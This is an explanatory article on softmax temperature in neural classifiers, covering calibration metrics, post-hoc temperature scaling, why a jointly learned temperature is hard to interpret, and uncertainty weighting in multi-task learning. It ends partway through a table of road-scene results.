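# Learned Softmax Temperatures and What They Say About a Model's Uncertainty

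## Temperature, confidence and calibration

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might assign a photograph to an animal species or a news article to a topic. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which output a probability for every class as well as a best guess. The network calculates these probabilities in a short final step, using a positive number called the temperature that sets how sharp or flat they are. Engineers usually hold the temperature at 1 during training and sometimes correct it afterwards on fresh data, but they can also train it along with the network's other parameters. Whether the trained value measures the model's uncertainty depends on what a temperature does to probabilities and on what "uncertain" means.

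### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class. These numbers, the logits, can be positive or negative and need not add up to anything. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it exponentiates each logit, which makes every number positive, and divides by the total, which makes them sum to 1. With the temperature T included, the probability of class k is

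pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the logits. Many papers multiply the logits by a number instead of dividing them. That multiplier is the scale, β = 1/T, so a high temperature is a small scale. The vocabulary comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the chance of finding a system in each of its possible states at a given temperature, with minus the logit in the role of the state's energy.

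Take three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0.

| T | β | Probabilities | Loss if the first class is correct | Loss if the third class is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.14 | 4.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.41 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 0.68 | 1.68 |

The first class has the highest probability in every row, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number cannot change their order. As T grows without limit, the three probabilities approach one third each, and as T shrinks towards zero, the probability of the first class approaches one. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising T never lowers a prediction's entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. The same holds for most other reasonable measures of spread. The paper also gives a geometric interpretation, in which the tempered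 distribution is the closest to the original among all distributions with the same entropy as the tempered one. Closeness here is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

(These guarantees cover one prediction at a time. Language models apply the temperature afresh to each successive word fragment, and Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-step example in which a higher temperature lowers the entropy of the whole sequence.)

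The two loss columns show the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. The average of this loss over many examples is called the negative log-likelihood (NLL) or cross-entropy, and training normally minimises it. A low temperature gives a small loss when the top class is right and a large one when it is wrong. So the temperature with the lowest average loss depends on how often the top class is right, and therefore on the data.

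### What calibration means

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its top class. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example that out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. If only 65 are, the model is overconfident. Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions. We can't check a 70% forecast for a single patient, but as Chatterjee and Barber (2026) explain in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, we can check whether about 70% of all the patients who received that forecast have the disease.

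This version of the test checks only the probability given to the top class. A stricter version checks the probability given to every class, which sometimes matters. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a diagnosis system that assigns a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer. The patient needs the 10% to be accurate too. The paper also points out that calibration alone is of little use. If a set of images is half cats and half dogs, a model that answers 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help tell them apart.

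### Measuring it

The usual way to show calibration is a reliability diagram, which groups predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident, because its accuracy is then lower than its confidence. *Calibration in Deep Learning*, a survey by Wang (2023), reverses these positions. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds.

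Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. It takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps with weights according to bin size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracy in bin m − confidence in bin m|

where nₘ of the n predictions fall into bin m. Suppose 60 predictions have an average confidence of 0.90 and 48 of them are right, while another 40 have an average confidence of 0.60 and 26 of them are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Now put all 100 into a single bin. Average confidence is 0.78, accuracy is 0.74, and ECE drops to 0.04. The model is the same; the overconfidence of the first group and the underconfidence of the second have partly cancelled.

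Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can understate the calibration error in this way but never overstate it. For any choice of bins, they construct a case where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was smaller in their experiments on real data. For an image classifier on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, they measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins after recalibration, and with finer bins they found that the true error was at least twice that.

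Finer bins tend to inflate ECE. With few predictions in each bin, the measured accuracy is noisy, and because ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's error, the noise adds up instead of averaging out. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that this upward bias is larger for less accurate models. In one family of image networks, the more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof that, for the squared version of ECE, no estimator is reliable for every possible data distribution, however large the sample. Most papers still report ECE, and small differences in it deserve suspicion.

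Neither NLL nor the Brier score needs bins. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. At T = 1, the example above has a Brier score of 0.18 if the first class is correct and 1.33 if the third is. The Brier score cannot exceed 2, but NLL has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate an average NLL. Both are proper losses, which means a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probabilities.

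However, both also reward accuracy. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, set out the known decomposition, in which the expected value of a proper loss is a calibration error plus a remainder, the uncertainty about the label that is left once the model's output is known. If one network has a lower NLL than another, the difference could come from either term. But changing T maps probability vectors one-to-one, so the outputs carry the same information and the remainder does not change. When two sets of predictions differ only in their temperature, any difference in their expected NLL is therefore a difference in calibration, which makes NLL a good criterion for choosing T.

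### Two kinds of uncertainty

A probability of 0.5 can have two different causes. The label may be noisy, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a blurred digit could be a 1 or a 7, and people who label such images disagree. Or the model may have seen too few similar inputs to know, which is called epistemic uncertainty. In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) compare the first to a consultation where several doctors all say they are too uncertain to make a diagnosis, and the second to one where each doctor is sure but they contradict one another. The average of the doctors' probabilities can be identical in both cases.

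*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that there are exceptions to the usual rule of thumb that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty and leaves aleatoric uncertainty unchanged. Suppose all the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, and a single hidden bit determines the labels in a second region. Uncertainty about the second region's labels is then entirely epistemic, but more data from the first region cannot reduce it, while one label from the second removes it. A temperature fitted to data from the first region cannot reflect this uncertainty either, because those data do not depend on the hidden bit.

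Even in ordinary cases, one global temperature cannot separate uncertainty due to noisy labels from uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs. If an ambiguous image and an unfamiliar one produce the same logits, they get the same probabilities at every T. With only two classes, changing T cannot change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Heiss and colleagues describe the problem for an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged. If the ensemble overestimates label noise and underestimates its uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs, lowering the temperature makes it overconfident far from the training data, and raising it makes it underconfident where the labels are noisy. Their remedy uses two constants, one for the temperature of each network and one for the disagreement between networks. It requires several networks, because a single one has no disagreement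 to adjust.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) lists published claims that softmax outputs cannot capture epistemic uncertainty at all. The claims differ on whether the outputs reflect only label noise or the total of label noise and epistemic uncertainty, but none supports treating a single network's softmax as a measure of what the network doesn't know.

### Correcting the temperature after training

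Guo and colleagues made temperature the standard tool for repairing calibration. Their finding in 2017 was that deep networks of the time were badly overconfident, which they traced to networks overfitting NLL while their accuracy still improved. The repair, post-hoc temperature scaling, goes like this:

1. Train the network as usual with T = 1, and keep some labelled examples out of the training.
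2. Freeze all the weights, the numbers that training has adjusted.
3. Run the held-out examples through the network once and store their logits.
4. Find the single T that gives the lowest average NLL on them, and divide all future logits by it.

Suppose that 100 held-out examples all have the logits 2, 1 and 0, and that the first class is correct for 51 of them, the second for 31 and the third for 18. At T = 1 the network gives the first class a probability of 0.67 but is right only 51% of the time. The average NLL is 1.48 at T = 0.5, 1.08 at T = 1 and 1.02 at T = 2. It is lowest at about T = 1.9, where confidence nearly equals accuracy.

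The mathematics behind step 4 is simple. In terms of β, the average loss over n held-out examples is

L(β) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ log Σⱼ exp(β zᵢⱼ) − β zᵢ,correct ]

The slope of the loss with respect to β is the average logit under the model's probabilities minus the average logit of the correct class. At the minimum the two are equal. In the example, the correct classes have an average logit of 1.33, while the average under the probabilities at T = 1 is 1.58, so β has to decrease. The second derivative is a variance, which cannot be negative, so the loss is convex and any local minimum is also a global one. Mattei and Loureiro show that the minimum is unique as long as the classifier gets at least one held-out example wrong. If it gets none wrong, the loss keeps falling as β grows, and the best temperature is in effect zero. They think the most likely cause is a held-out set that is too small, and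 suggest capping β at 1 or adding some smoothing.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26% this way. They used 15 bins, so Kumar and colleagues' objection applies and the 1.26% may well be too low, but a drop of that size does not come from binning. The error rate stayed at 27.83%. Matrix scaling is a more flexible correction that multiplies the logits by a full matrix W and adds a vector b. Here it has about 10,000 parameters and only 5,000 held-out images to fit them on. It raised the ECE to 25.49% and the error rate to 38.77%.

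Post-hoc scaling can also correct underconfidence. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several newer image networks are underconfident on familiar data, and that fitting T cut the ECE of one of them, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. But a T fitted on one set of data does not necessarily suit other data. On heavily corrupted images, the correction raised the ECE of another network they tested, EVA, by 0.018 at the second-worst level of corruption and by 0.034 at the worst.

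Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 fitted β to the forecasts of two-class models to test their calibration. A well-calibrated model should have a fitted β of 1. If β is above 1, in Cox's words, the probabilities "do not vary enough", and if it is below 1, they "vary too much". The method is now an option in scikit-learn, a widely used software library.

Mattei and Loureiro also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes the predicted class, which explains why so crude a correction is hard to improve on. If a correction of the form Wz + b, which includes matrix scaling, keeps the same top class for all logits z, then W must multiply every logit by the same positive β. Anything else W and b do amounts to adding the same number to every logit. This shift doesn't affect the softmax output, because it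 cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so only temperature scaling remains. A more flexible correction with the same guarantee has to be nonlinear, for example a temperature that a second network predicts for each input.

### Training the temperature instead

The alternative to fitting the temperature post hoc is to make T, or β, a trainable parameter from the start. Gradient descent, which adjusts each weight slightly to lower the training loss, then adjusts the temperature too. This adds one parameter and needs no held-out data. The learned temperature has the same place in the softmax formula as the post-hoc one, but it may not mean the same thing.

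That assumption raises three questions. What does the learned temperature mean when the network can also scale its logits through its weights? How is the temperature affected by being fitted to the same training data as the weights? And how does the resulting calibration compare with that of a network trained at T = 1 and corrected afterwards?

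## What the mathematics says a learned temperature can mean

In an ordinary classifier, a learned temperature has no meaning by itself, because the last layer of the network can do the same job.

### The last layer can absorb the temperature

The last layer calculates the logits as z = Wh + b, where h is the feature vector, the list of numbers that the earlier layers produce for an input. W is a matrix with one row of weights for each class (the class vectors), and b holds one constant for each class. The softmax then receives z/T. Multiplying W, b and T by the same positive number leaves z/T unchanged, so every probability stays the same. Two networks with temperatures of 0.5 and 5 can therefore give the same probabilities for every input, with neither more certain than the other.

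The data can determine only the overall scale of the logits, the numbers that enter the softmax. For given features, this scale is the product of β and ‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries of W and b. How training divides that product between β and ‖W‖ depends on the optimiser.

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, studied redundancies of this kind, where multiplying one group of parameters by a constant and dividing another group by it leaves the loss unchanged. They prove a conservation law for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps: the difference between the two groups' sums of squares never changes. Applied to the scale and the last layer, it says that

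β² − ‖W‖² = constant

The starting values therefore determine how the logit scale is divided between β and ‖W‖. Suppose training raises the product β‖W‖ from 10 to 30. If β starts at 1 and ‖W‖ at 10, they end at 2.9 and 10.4. Swapping the starting values swaps the final values. The logit scale is the same in both cases, but the learned temperatures differ by a factor of 3.6.

The learned temperature also depends on how it is parameterized. Some programs train the logarithm of β, which keeps β positive, and others train T directly. By the same reasoning, each choice has its own conserved quantity. In the table, β starts at 10 and ‖W‖ at 1, and training again raises the product β‖W‖ to 30.

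| Trained parameter | What gradient flow conserves | Final β | Final T |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | β² − ‖W‖² | 10.4 | 0.097 |
| log β | log β − ‖W‖²/2 | 19.6 | 0.051 |
| T | T² + ‖W‖² | 29.9 | 0.033 |

Earlier layers add more redundancy. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. We can multiply all the weights into such a neuron by a positive constant and divide all the weights out of it by the same constant without changing the network's output. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (2026) gives one conservation law per hidden neuron for a two-layer ReLU network. So the logit scale depends on weights throughout the network, and fixing ‖W‖ would not determine β, because the earlier layers could still lengthen h.

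### Weight decay and learning rates break the tie

Real training does not follow these laws exactly, because most engineers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and because their steps are not infinitely small. Kunin and colleagues worked out both effects. With weight decay of strength λ, the initial difference between the sums of squares shrinks in proportion to exp(−2λt), where t is training time. Finite steps add a term that depends on which group has had the larger gradients. These formulas matched the measured weights of VGG-16, an image network, almost perfectly.

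When weight decay is strong enough, the difference goes to zero. A product of 30 then splits evenly, with β and ‖W‖ both near 5.5. The split no longer depends on the starting values, but it doesn't reflect the uncertainty of the data either, because weight decay simply favors the split with the smallest sum of squares.

Weight decay also makes the redundant parameter β affect the model's confidence. With β fixed at 1, a logit scale of s incurs a penalty of λs²/2. If β is trainable and also subject to weight decay, the smallest penalty, reached by dividing the scale equally between W and β, is only λs. For s = 30, the penalty falls from 450λ to 30λ, which allows larger logits. If the programmer exempts β from weight decay, the penalty no longer restrains the logits, because the optimiser can keep shrinking W and raising β, which lowers the penalty without changing any prediction. β then has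 no optimum and drifts upwards for as long as training lasts.

The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, is also tied to the temperature. In *Temperature check*, Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020) trained networks at many fixed values of β. Early in training, networks with different β follow the same path if they start with equal scaled logits and have the same product of learning rate and β². For example, β = 0.1 with a learning rate of 1 starts out like β = 1 with a learning rate of 0.01. Later the paths separate, and accuracy can depend strongly on β. For one type of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the best β was about 10 with batch normalisation (a step that rescales the signals inside the network) and about 0.01 without it. Both versions used the same images and labels, so the ambiguity of the data can't explain this thousandfold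 difference. Without batch normalisation, the logits mostly ended up at a similar size whatever the value of β.

Agarwala and colleagues set β by hand. When β is trainable, its learning rate also matters. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) make the temperature learn more slowly than the rest of the network, and this rate is the only extra setting in their method.

### Normalising makes β identifiable

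A normalised classifier removes the redundancy by scaling each feature vector and each class vector to length 1 and leaving out the constants b. Each logit is then the cosine of the angle between the features and a class vector, a number between −1 and 1. Multiplying W by 10 now has no effect, because the normalisation divides it out. Both normalisations are necessary, because if only the class vectors had length 1, the earlier layers could still make h longer.

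In such a network, different values of β give different probabilities for the same cosines, so β can be estimated from the data. With two classes and β = 1, the highest possible probability is 0.88, which requires a cosine of 1 with one class and −1 with the other. With 1,000 classes and β = 1, it is below 0.01, even in the impossible best case where all 999 other cosines are −1. A normalised classifier with many classes therefore needs a large β to assign a high probability to any class, so a large value is not a sign of overconfidence.

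Even when β is identifiable, its best value depends on the network's cosines, which training can change by moving features closer to the right class vector or further from the wrong ones. Comparing β between two normalised classifiers is therefore informative only if their cosines are similarly spread.

### The gradient

In joint training, β follows the same slope that post-hoc scaling sets to zero. For one example with logits z and correct class y, that slope is

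dL/dβ = Σₖ pₖ zₖ − z_y

The slope of the loss with respect to the inverse temperature β is the average logit under the model's probabilities, minus the logit of the correct class. If the correct class's logit is above this average, the slope is negative and gradient descent raises β, which sharpens the probabilities. If it is below, β falls. The loss is convex in β when the weights are fixed, but in joint training the weights change at every step, so the minimum that β moves toward changes too.

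At the minimum of the loss, the expected and actual logits agree on average over the data used for fitting, but not necessarily for any single example. Guo and colleagues show that, of all the ways to assign probabilities that satisfy this condition, the softmax with the fitted temperature has the highest entropy. Post-hoc scaling satisfies the condition on held-out examples, while joint learning satisfies it on the training examples, so a jointly learned β summarizes how well the network fits its training set.

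An ordinary classifier can satisfy the condition even without a trainable β, because multiplying W and b by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by it. So if a network with T fixed at 1 has reached a minimum of its training loss without weight decay, changing the temperature cannot lower that loss further. Fitting T afterwards on the same training data would return exactly 1. With weight decay, the fitted T would be below 1, because the penalty keeps the logits smaller than the training loss alone would make them. Such a network is underconfident on its training data but can still be overconfident on new data.

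### A two-class example

Suppose a classifier has two classes and always gives its preferred class a logit exactly 1 higher than the other. This gap is the margin. Its confidence is then 1/(1 + exp(−β)) on every input. If it misclassifies a fraction ε of the examples, the average loss is

L(β) = (1 − ε) log(1 + exp(−β)) + ε log(1 + exp(β))

Setting the slope to zero gives a confidence of 1 − ε, which is the accuracy, and

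β = ln((1 − ε)/ε)

The best-fitting β is the log-odds of being right. Suppose the classifier gets 1% of its training examples and 10% of its test examples wrong. Fitting on the training set gives β = ln 99 = 4.60, but the best value for new data is ln 9 = 2.20, so post-hoc scaling would divide the jointly scaled logits by a T of about 2.1. On test data, the model is 99% confident but 90% accurate with the training-set value, and its NLL is 0.47. The corrected value lowers the NLL to 0.33.

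The next table keeps the test error at 10% and changes only the training error.

| Training error | Learned β | Confidence | Test NLL | T that post-hoc scaling would find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.999 | 0.69 | 3.1 |
| 0.01% | 9.21 | 0.9999 | 0.92 | 4.2 |
| 0 | no finite value | approaches 1 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

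Once training error is down to 1%, each further tenfold reduction adds about 2.3 to β and between 0.22 and 0.23 to the test NLL. At a training error of 0.1%, the model is right nine times out of ten, but its test NLL is about the same as that of a model that always predicts 50%.

The margin of 1 was an arbitrary choice. With a margin of 2, every β in the table would halve and nothing else would change, because β and the scale of the logits are redundant. The best β also depends on the number of classes. If there are K classes, the margin is 1, and all the logits except the highest are tied, the best β is ln((K − 1)(1 − ε)/ε). For a training error of 1%, this is 4.6 with two classes and 11.5 with 1,000. So to recover the training accuracy from β, we would also have to know the margins and the number of classes. Real networks have a different margin for every input, so we would have to look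 at the logits.

### "Confident everywhere"

Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, argue that a jointly learned temperature will not work. They have in mind a temperature that the network outputs for each input, but most of the argument applies to a single T as well. It goes like this:

1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer disappears only when the correct class gets a probability of 1. To get there, training keeps enlarging the weights, which makes the network overconfident.
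2. A trainable T might seem to relieve the weights of this, because lowering T sharpens the probabilities just as well.
3. However, every correctly classified example pushes T down.
4. Training accuracy usually approaches 100%, so T falls "without any moderation".
5. The network gets almost no examples of its own mistakes, and so it "just learns to be confident everywhere".

Step 3 follows from the gradient above. When the prediction is correct, z_y is the highest logit, and no average of the logits can exceed it. The paper's formula for the gradient leaves out the softmax denominator, but its sign is right. Joy and colleagues used the argument to motivate their own method, which predicts a temperature for each input after training. They did not test the argument by training a temperature jointly.

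Step 4 is less secure, because "approaches 100%" could mean that a few training mistakes remain or that none do. In the two-class example, a correct prediction made with confidence p pushes β up with a force of 1 − p, and a wrong one pushes it down with a force of p. At a confidence of 0.99, one mistake balances 99 correct predictions, so β stops at 4.60 when the training error is 1%. The temperature keeps falling indefinitely only if the model makes no training mistakes.

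However, a mistake pushes β down only when the correct class's logit is below the model's expected logit. Suppose there are 100 classes, and the network gives its top class a logit of 2, the correct class 1.9, and the other 98 classes 0. At β = 1 the expected logit is only about 0.25, so this wrong prediction pushes β up, as a correct one would.

Step 5 applies more strongly to a per-input temperature than to a single one. Fitting a single T requires only the balance between right and wrong predictions, but a module that sets T for each input has to learn which inputs the network gets wrong, and a handful of mistakes among tens of thousands of training images gives it little to learn from.

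### When the training data are separable

If the network gets every training example right, T keeps falling, but more and more slowly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) analysed this case in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* for linear classifiers, which calculate their logits directly from the inputs. The data are separable if some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly. Moving the weights further in the direction of that setting lowers the loss on every example, so the slope is never zero and no finite weights minimise the loss.

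Soudry and colleagues prove that, for a small enough learning rate, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder

where ŵ points in the direction that separates the classes with the widest possible margin. The remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets. They prove the same for the softmax with several classes, again for almost all datasets. The training loss falls as 1/t, while the norm of the weights grows with the logarithm of the training time.

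The two-class example shows where the logarithm comes from. With no training errors, the slope of the loss is −1/(1 + exp(β)), so β rises at a rate of about exp(−β). This makes β approximately log t, where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. If β starts at 1, it reaches 4.6 at t = 100 and 9.2 at t = 10,000, so doubling β requires squaring the training time. A jointly learned scale on separable data therefore depends mainly on when the engineer stopped training.

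This growth in the norm raises the loss on new data. The widest-margin direction classifies every training example correctly but usually misclassifies some new ones, and the loss on those grows in proportion to the norm. Test loss therefore also grows with log t, even while test error falls. Soudry and colleagues illustrate this with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisation, with T fixed at 1.

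| Epoch | 50 | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the last layer | 13.6 | 20.3 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.18 |

The norm grew by about 2.2 on average for each doubling of the training time, though quite unevenly. The proof covers a deep network only in special cases, such as when the features stop changing and only the last layer still trains, so the table illustrates the theory but does not follow from it. Guo and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, where test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test NLL got worse.

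Soudry and colleagues tell engineers not to worry about a rising validation loss, since it "does not actually represent the model getting worse". That is good advice for someone who only needs the predicted class, but the model is getting worse for anyone who needs the probabilities. Post-hoc scaling can largely repair this, because dividing the logits by T undoes the effect of a growing weight norm.

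### Where the premise fails

The premise of Joy and colleagues fits the training set of a small image benchmark well. They trained for 350 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the table above shows a training error of 0.07% after 400 epochs. In other settings, T might stop at a sensible value for three main reasons.

**Noisy labels.** If a random 10% of the labels are wrong and the network cannot memorise them, training error stays near 10%. The learned β in the two-class example is then 2.20, which is also right for new data with the same noise. But a large network usually can memorise the wrong labels. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies two-class linear models whose inputs have at least as many independent dimensions as there are training examples. Such data are always separable because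 the model can fit any list of labels exactly.

The result of Soudry and colleagues then applies to labels that are partly random. As the weights grow, every predicted probability goes to 0 or 1, while the true probabilities lie in between. Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent run to convergence has an unbounded expected loss on new data and a calibration error that does not go away. If it stops at the right moment, both the excess loss and the calibration error vanish as the training set grows. Their proof uses the true model to choose that moment, so it shows that a good stopping time exists but not how to find it in practice. An engineer would look for it with held-out data, which joint learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

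**Strong regularisation.** Suppose the two-class example has no training errors but the loss includes a penalty of λβ²/2. The best β is then finite, about 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and about 5.2 for λ = 0.001. The penalty stops T from falling indefinitely, but T's final value depends on λ, which the engineer chose. Early stopping is similar. Wu and colleagues show that, for a wide class of problems, stopping gradient descent early and adding a squared penalty give weights whose norms differ by a factor of between 0.585 and 3.415 and whose directions are at most 45 degrees apart.

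More regularisation can improve calibration. Guo and colleagues found that the calibration of a 110-layer network kept improving as they raised weight decay, well past the point where accuracy was best. An engineer who tunes weight decay for accuracy will therefore tend to choose too little for calibration.

Label smoothing is another form of regularisation that limits confidence directly. It takes a little of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it equally over all the classes. With two classes and 10% smoothing, the target for the correct class is 0.95, so the two-class example has a best β of ln 19 = 2.94 even if it makes no training errors. A network trained like this can easily be underconfident. Minderer and colleagues found that most of the image networks they tested were slightly overconfident on familiar data, but some were underconfident, with a best post-hoc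 temperature below 1. After they corrected the temperature on held-out data, networks trained without label smoothing had the lowest ECE on corrupted ImageNet photographs, so they recommend leaving out label smoothing and correcting the temperature after training.

If the network sees each training example only once, an example has not yet influenced any weight when the network calculates its loss, so it is in effect held out. The gradient for β is then an unbiased estimate of the gradient on new data from the same source, and β moves towards the value that post-hoc scaling would find. Overfitting cannot raise training accuracy above test accuracy. The argument weakens if the data contain many duplicates or the network makes further passes, and it does not apply to data from a different source. The redundancy also remains, so in an ordinary classifier trained this way, the overall logit scale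 may be well calibrated while T is still arbitrary.

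## Reading the learned value as the noise in a task

A learned temperature can have a definite meaning if the loss function gives it one. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, proposed such a loss for networks that learn several tasks at once. These networks usually minimise a weighted sum of the task losses, and their performance depends heavily on the weights. A depth error in metres and a classification loss have no common unit, and testing each choice of weights can take days.

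Their solution was to give each task a noise level σ, learn it by gradient descent along with the network's weights, and use it to set how much the task counts. They interpret σ as homoscedastic uncertainty, or task noise, which is label noise that is the same for every input but differs between tasks.

### From a likelihood to a loss

For a regression task, such as estimating depth, Kendall and colleagues assume that the true value is the network's output plus Gaussian noise with variance σ₁². If L₁ is the squared error, the negative log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

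L₁ / (2σ₁²) + log σ₁

A larger σ₁ shrinks the first term, so a noisy task counts for less, but it also increases the second term. For a single output, the sum is lowest when σ₁² equals the average squared error. This is the standard estimate of a noise variance, and it is accurate if the network's output is close to the true mean.

For a classification task, they divide the logits by σ₂² before the softmax, so σ₂² is the temperature T. Let L₂ be the ordinary cross-entropy at T = 1, and pₖ the probabilities at T = 1. The exact loss is then

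L₂ / σ₂² + log Σₖ pₖ^(1/σ₂²)

with the second term averaged over the examples. That term is needed because the powers of the probabilities no longer sum to 1. Kendall and colleagues replace it using a simplifying assumption:

(1/σ₂) Σₖ exp(zₖ/σ₂²) ≈ (Σₖ exp zₖ)^(1/σ₂²)

The two sides are equal at σ₂ = 1. The assumption turns the second term into log σ₂, and the loss for one regression output and one classification output becomes

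L₁ / (2σ₁²) + L₂ / σ₂² + log σ₁ + log σ₂

They write that this is easier to optimise and also gave better results.

In practice the network learns s = log σ² instead of σ. Any real number s gives a positive variance, so the loss never divides by zero. The classification part of the loss becomes exp(−s)·L₂ + s/2.

### What the approximation changes

The exact loss has no log σ penalty. Its second term never exceeds the logarithm of the number of classes, while log σ grows without limit as the temperature rises. If the model is almost certain of one class, the second term stays near zero over a wide range of temperatures, while log σ keeps changing.

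The two losses can also push σ² in different directions. At σ² = 1, the exact loss raises σ² if the model is overconfident, meaning that L₂ is larger than the average entropy of its predictions. The approximate loss raises σ² if L₂ is larger than 0.5, regardless of the entropy. So even at σ² = 1, where the approximate loss has the correct value, its gradient can be wrong.

In *Investigating Uncertainty Weighting for Multi-Task Learning*, Kirchdorfer, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) argue that the approximation fails when σ is far from 1 or when one logit dominates. They consider it more accurate when the logits are nearly equal, but this is true only when there are few classes. With 1,000 equal logits and σ² = 2, the exact term is 3.45, while the approximation, log σ, is 0.35.

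Setting the slope of L/σ² + log σ to zero gives

σ² = 2L

The learned "temperature" σ² is twice the task's training loss. A loss of 0.5 gives σ² = 1, and a loss of 0.01 gives σ² = 0.02. An untrained classifier with 1,000 classes has a loss of about 6.9, so its best σ² is about 13.8 before it has learned anything about the noise in the labels.

In the two-class example from the previous section, suppose training has already adjusted the margin so that confidence equals accuracy on the training set. The exact loss then has its minimum at T = 1 in every row.

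| Training error | Training loss L | Best T, exact loss | Best σ², approximate loss | Confidence after dividing the logits by σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.61 | 1 | 1.22 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 1 | 0.11 | almost exactly 1 |

Using σ² as a temperature would therefore ruin a network that fits its training data well. The approximate loss doesn't require this, because L is the loss at T = 1 and σ only scales L, without entering the softmax. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) draws this distinction in another context, separating a "tempered" likelihood, which divides the log-probability by T, from a properly normalised softmax with scaled logits.

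The approximation does have one advantage, which is that it makes σ² identifiable, although the quantity it identifies is the training loss. In the exact loss, the network can still absorb the temperature into its logits, as *It Is Likely That Your Loss Should be a Likelihood* (2020) also warns. In the approximate loss, rescaling the logits changes L, and σ cannot undo that change.

That loss reflects label noise only until the network memorises the wrong labels. With a random 10% of the labels wrong in a two-class task, σ² is about 0.65 for a network that has learned only the true pattern, and it falls towards zero as the network memorises the errors.

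The approximate loss also stops corresponding to a valid likelihood. Its lowest value for a given L is ½ + ½ log(2L), which is negative once L is below 0.18. At L = 0.01 it is −1.46, which would mean a probability of 4.3 for the correct class. This value has no lower limit, so the network can always reduce it by pushing the loss of an easy task closer to zero.

### The road-scene experiments

Kendall and colleagues tested their loss on CityScapes, a set of street photographs with 2,975 training and 500 validation images. One network had to assign each pixel to a class such as road or car (semantic segmentation), find the centre of the object each pixel belonged to (instance segmentation), and estimate inverse depth. The first is a classification task and the other two are regressions. These are the validation results at reduced resolution:

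| Training | Weights (segmentation, instance, depth) | Segmentation overlap | Instance error (pixels) | Inverse-depth error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | none | 59.4% | 4.61 | 0.640 |
| Equal weights | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 50.1% | 3.79 | 0.592 |
| Best fixed weights from a search | 0.89, 0.01, 0.10 | 62.8% | 3.61 | 0.549 |
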